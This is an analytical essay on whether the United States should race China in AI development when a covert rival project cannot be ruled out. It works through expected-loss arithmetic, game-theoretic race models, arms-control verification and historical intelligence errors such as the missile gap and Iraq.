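A government that cannot rule out a hidden rival still has to decide whether racing is worth what it costs. A simple rule shows what the decision depends on:

- *p* is the chance that a hidden rival project exists and can pull ahead.
- *D* is the loss if it does.
- *a* is the share of that loss that racing would prevent.
- *r* is the added cost of racing, from accidents and from the rival's response.

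Racing is worthwhile when *p* × *a* × *D* is greater than *r*, where *p* is the probability that the rival's secret project exists, *D* is the loss it would cause, *a* is the share of that loss racing would prevent, and *r* is the harm racing itself would do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *D* is 100, *a* is 0.3 and *r* is 6. Racing then prevents a loss of 30 if the project exists, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 6/30, or 20%. Someone who gives even odds to each of the four claims in the hidden-rival scenario has a *p* of about 6%, well below the threshold. If racing would prevent only 5% of the loss, it would not be worthwhile even if Washington were certain that the project existed.

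The common argument that even a tiny chance of such an enormous loss justifies racing holds only if *r* stays the same as *D* rises. If *D* is 1,000 and *r* is still 6, the threshold falls to 2%. But much of the harm from racing is a greater chance of losing control of the AI, which could be as bad as losing to the rival. In that case, an *r* of 6 means a 6% chance of losing 100. When the stakes are ten times as high, *r* is 60 and the threshold is 20% again. Racing then has to reduce the chance of defeat by more than it raises the chance of losing control, however bad both would be.

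### When the rival uses the same rule

Suppose Washington puts *p* at 25%. It should apparently race, because 7.5 is more than 6. But Beijing cannot see inside American projects either, and an American race gives it a reason to start its own. Suppose a Chinese race would double *p* to 50%, add accident risks worth another 6 to both countries, and cut the share of the loss that American racing prevents from 30% to 20%. The expected losses for the United States are then:

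| Who races | Loss from a hidden Chinese lead | Loss from accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| United States only | 17.5 | 6 | 23.5 |
| Both | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| China only | 50 | 6 | 56 |

If the United States races, the expected loss falls slightly if China ignores it but more than doubles if China joins in. In the original rule, China's response raises *r* from 6 to 34.5. If China would otherwise hold back, Washington should start racing only if it is about 95% sure that China won't respond. But once China is racing, Washington does better to race too, so neither side wants to stop first.

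Supporters of racing say that China will race anyway. If there is already a 50% chance of that, racing is worthwhile for the United States as long as it doesn't raise the chance to about 60% or more. The argument therefore depends on how much American conduct changes Chinese conduct, and much less on how frightening a Chinese lead would be.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expresses doubt that China is racing yet, citing less secrecy and looser controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. It also warns that China may feel compelled to race if the American account of a race becomes widely accepted. China's public behaviour cannot rule out a covert project, but it suggests that China could still speed up in response to the United States.

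This is the security dilemma applied to AI. Robert Jervis, the political scientist who developed the idea in the 1970s, thought the dilemma was worst when attack was easier than defence and nobody could tell preparations for the two apart. AI fits the second condition well, because a model that finds software flaws can help repair or exploit them, and observers outside its data centre can't tell which it is doing.

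### What knowing more would be worth

If Washington puts *p* at 25% and China does not respond, racing blind gains an average of 7.5 − 6, or 1.5. If intelligence agencies could first find out whether the project existed, Washington would race only if it did. That gives a 25% chance of gaining 24, an average of 6. Knowing is therefore worth 6 − 1.5, or 4.5, which is three times the gain from racing blind. This assumes that finding out takes no time.

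Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also thinks ignorance is the main danger, because states miscalculate when they are unsure what their rivals can do. She thinks a fast approach to AGI might therefore be safer than a long, uncertain one, provided governments can follow each other's progress through published tests and signs such as energy use. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners. He notes that outside testing of new models now typically takes days or weeks, whereas companies used to hold some models back for months.

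Kreps's proposal depends on the race being both fast and visible, but racing states have good reason to hide their work. She concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays closed may put itself at a disadvantage. A more surprising objection is that two rivals who can see each other clearly may take greater risks.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

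A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if the other team succeeds. At an enmity of 1, a team sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, both teams choose full safety if neither knows even its own capability. If each knows only its own, it sets its safety at half its capability, because a weak team has to take risks to win. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose any more safety, the follower could overtake it by choosing less.

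Suppose the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. With private information, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. With public information, it has a lead of only 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. But if the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.6, public information removes a 10% risk, because the leader can see that it has time to be careful. Averaged over every possible pair, the close races matter more:

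| What the teams know | Chance of disaster (enmity 1, *µ* = 2) | Chance of disaster (enmity 0.5, *µ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In the right-hand column, the teams are less hostile and closer in skill, so cutting corners gains them more. Here, disaster is less likely when teams know about their rivals than when they know only about themselves. So the finding that knowledge is dangerous holds only for some races.

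*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the earlier model, in which the team with the higher score always wins. Here that team is only more likely to win, and a number called decisiveness sets how much more likely. A team that is 0.2 ahead wins about 88% of the time if decisiveness is 10, but only 60% of the time if it is 2. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners improves a team's chances only a little, so both teams are more careful.

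In the paper's main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of discovering a wide gap outweighs the danger of discovering a narrow one. In the paper's model, a race is also more dangerous if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. This condition probably holds for AI, since both sides would be running powerful systems long before either had won.

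People who most fear a hidden rival tend to believe in high decisiveness, meaning that a lead of a few months would settle everything. If they are right, proof that the two countries are level could make the race more reckless, but proof that China is well behind should calm it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a lagging state does not use a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable.

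None of these models quite fits a covert project, because in them each side knows it has a rival and is unsure only of the rival's ability. They fit a known company with an unreleased AI system much better.

### Secrecy and mutual restraint

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two competing companies would slow down without being forced to. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. If the best AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits.

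If the risk is low, both states race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, because each state would rather be careful even when the other is not. At intermediate levels of risk, they face a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's, in which racing and restraint can both be stable.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each company see its rival's work only after a delay. Each keeps to the safe pace unless it sees that the other has exceeded it, in which case it races from then on. Suppose the safe pace is half of full speed and the delay is six months. A company that cheats would gain a lead of three months of full-speed progress before its rival could react. If the delay were nine months, as long as it took outsiders to learn of OpenAI's faster progress, the lead would be four and a half months. At intermediate levels of risk, the companies keep to the safe pace only if the delay is short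 enough. A covert project might stay hidden for years, so the threat to race in response would hardly deter it.

If the risk of catastrophe is high, restraint can survive any delay in detecting cheating, because a country that cheats endangers itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues instead that even a terrible risk does not slow the race, because a catastrophe would hit every competitor alike and the risk therefore cancels out when each compares waiting with going ahead. But the risk cancels out only if a competitor's own haste does not make a catastrophe more likely. If it does, going ahead is riskier than waiting.

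Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence favours restraint. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, which assumes that a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, pausing is rational in more cases as this doubt grows, because neither side can be confident of gaining anything from a sprint. A government that is unsure only about its rival has a reason to hurry. Washington is unsure about both, but people who argue that a rival may secretly be ahead usually leave out the doubt about the technology.

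### Why states refuse the inspections that would reassure them

Inspections could shorten the delay, but states rarely agree to them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough that secret cheating would probably fail, but not so much that their government could use what they learned to win a war or an arms race. For example, if Washington needed a 60% chance of catching a secret project each year, and the most access China could safely give provided only a 40% chance, no deal would satisfy both.

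Without this trade-off, a deal would always be possible in their model, even if a cheating state could quickly gain a decisive weapon. China could open every site to inspection, so Washington would see any cheating at once and be no worse off than without a deal. While the deal held, both sides would save the cost of arming.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships because spies could easily count them. The same governments failed to limit aircraft, since a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and only close inspection would have detected the switch. Britain refused such inspection partly because inspectors would have seen how few military supplies it had.

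AI is more like the aircraft than the battleships. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so mixed that inspectors would have to look into both economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on ways to make military AI distinguishable, such as watermarks or separate hardware. This would help with declared systems, but not with a covert project, which would omit the watermark.

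Better verification tools can ease the trade-off. Satellites made the SALT I agreement of 1972 possible because each side could count the other's missile silos from above. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They settled for much narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type and revealed little else. An equivalent for AI would have to show how much computation a data centre had done without exposing the model or the code.

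### False alarms and missed warnings

The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared Germany would build one first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, so the fear was reasonable, and losing such a race to the Nazis would have been catastrophic. But by 1942, the German army had given up on building a bomb before the war ended. American investigators found papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 showing how little the Germans had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning that there was no German bomb to fear, but the project went on and tested its bomb in July 1945. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about the danger in 1939, told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

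Racing was probably right in 1942 under the simple rule. By the end of 1944, *p* was close to zero and the original reason for the race had gone. A programme that starts because of uncertainty can easily continue after the uncertainty is resolved.

The "missile gap" was a false alarm that the Soviet Union encouraged. After it launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he hoped the Americans would think they were too far behind to compete. The American air force estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, but the United States responded by hurrying to build its own. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

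In August 1960 an American spy satellite returned its first photographs of Soviet territory. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had four such missiles, and the United States had 40. The American build-up continued anyway and passed 1,000 missiles by 1967. In 1962 Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his weakness, and the crisis that followed brought both countries close to nuclear war. Satellites could correct the overestimate because missiles, unlike an AI model's abilities, show up in photographs.

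Governments have also missed real progress by their rivals. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a low priority because his government underestimated the Soviet one, and Sputnik took the government by surprise. The United States launched its own satellite within four months, so it lost little except prestige from the mistake.

Iraq was a more serious case. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American intelligence did not know how close Saddam Hussein was to a nuclear weapon. Iraq then hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American analysts had learned that it was good at hiding things. Coe and Vaynman show that the analysts' conclusion in 2002 that the programmes were still running was mainly a presumption, and that the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them. Saddam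 blocked inspectors from his palaces and security offices because he feared they would help Washington overthrow him. American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

A government that has missed one secret programme may later suspect another that doesn't exist. Americans surprised by DeepSeek could make the same mistake about a covert Chinese project. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, Trump called the model a wake-up call, and some commentators compared it to Sputnik.

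The warning had been public, since DeepSeek had shown a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024 and released the underlying model, V3, in December. The widely quoted training cost of less than $6 million covered only V3's final training run, not the earlier research. Observers had underestimated DeepSeek and then briefly overestimated its achievement, since Chinese models did not go on to overtake American ones. Amodei responded within days by arguing for tighter chip controls, while others thought a cheap Chinese model proved that the controls had failed.

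Secrecy does not always lead to a race. South Africa secretly built six atomic bombs by 1990 and then dismantled them. Emery-Xu and colleagues think its secrecy helped avoid a race, because its rivals did not know what they had to match. The outcome was good partly because South Africa never used the bombs.

### What would change the answer

Washington could learn things that would move the threshold a long way without finding out anything about a hidden project. Starting from the original example, in which *p* has to be above 20%:

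| What Washington might learn | Effect on the example | *p* needed for racing to pay |
|---|---|---|
| More chips and faster work would stop most rivals from pulling ahead | *a* rises from 0.3 to 0.6 | 10% |
| New methods make fast development much safer | *r* falls from 6 to 3 | 10% |
| A secret lead takes years to turn into weapons or wealth | *D* falls from 100 to 50 | 40% |
| Haste causes twice as many serious accidents as expected | *r* rises from 6 to 12 | 40% |
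| China would race in response, but not otherwise | *r* rises from 6 to 34.5 | Racing never pays |

Evidence about how China responds to American moves would matter most, and some of it is observable. If China's spending, secrecy and demands on its AI companies increase soon after moves such as the new Super Intelligence Force, American racing is probably provoking Chinese racing. If they follow China's five-year plans regardless of what the United States does, the case for racing is much stronger. One or two such episodes would prove little, because both governments also react to the same new AI models.

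*p* could rise quickly. A credible defector, or an attack that no known model could carry out, might raise it from 5% to well over 20% in a week, and Washington would then have good reason to reconsider. But if the rival's project was already far ahead by then, racing might still prevent too little of the loss to be worthwhile.
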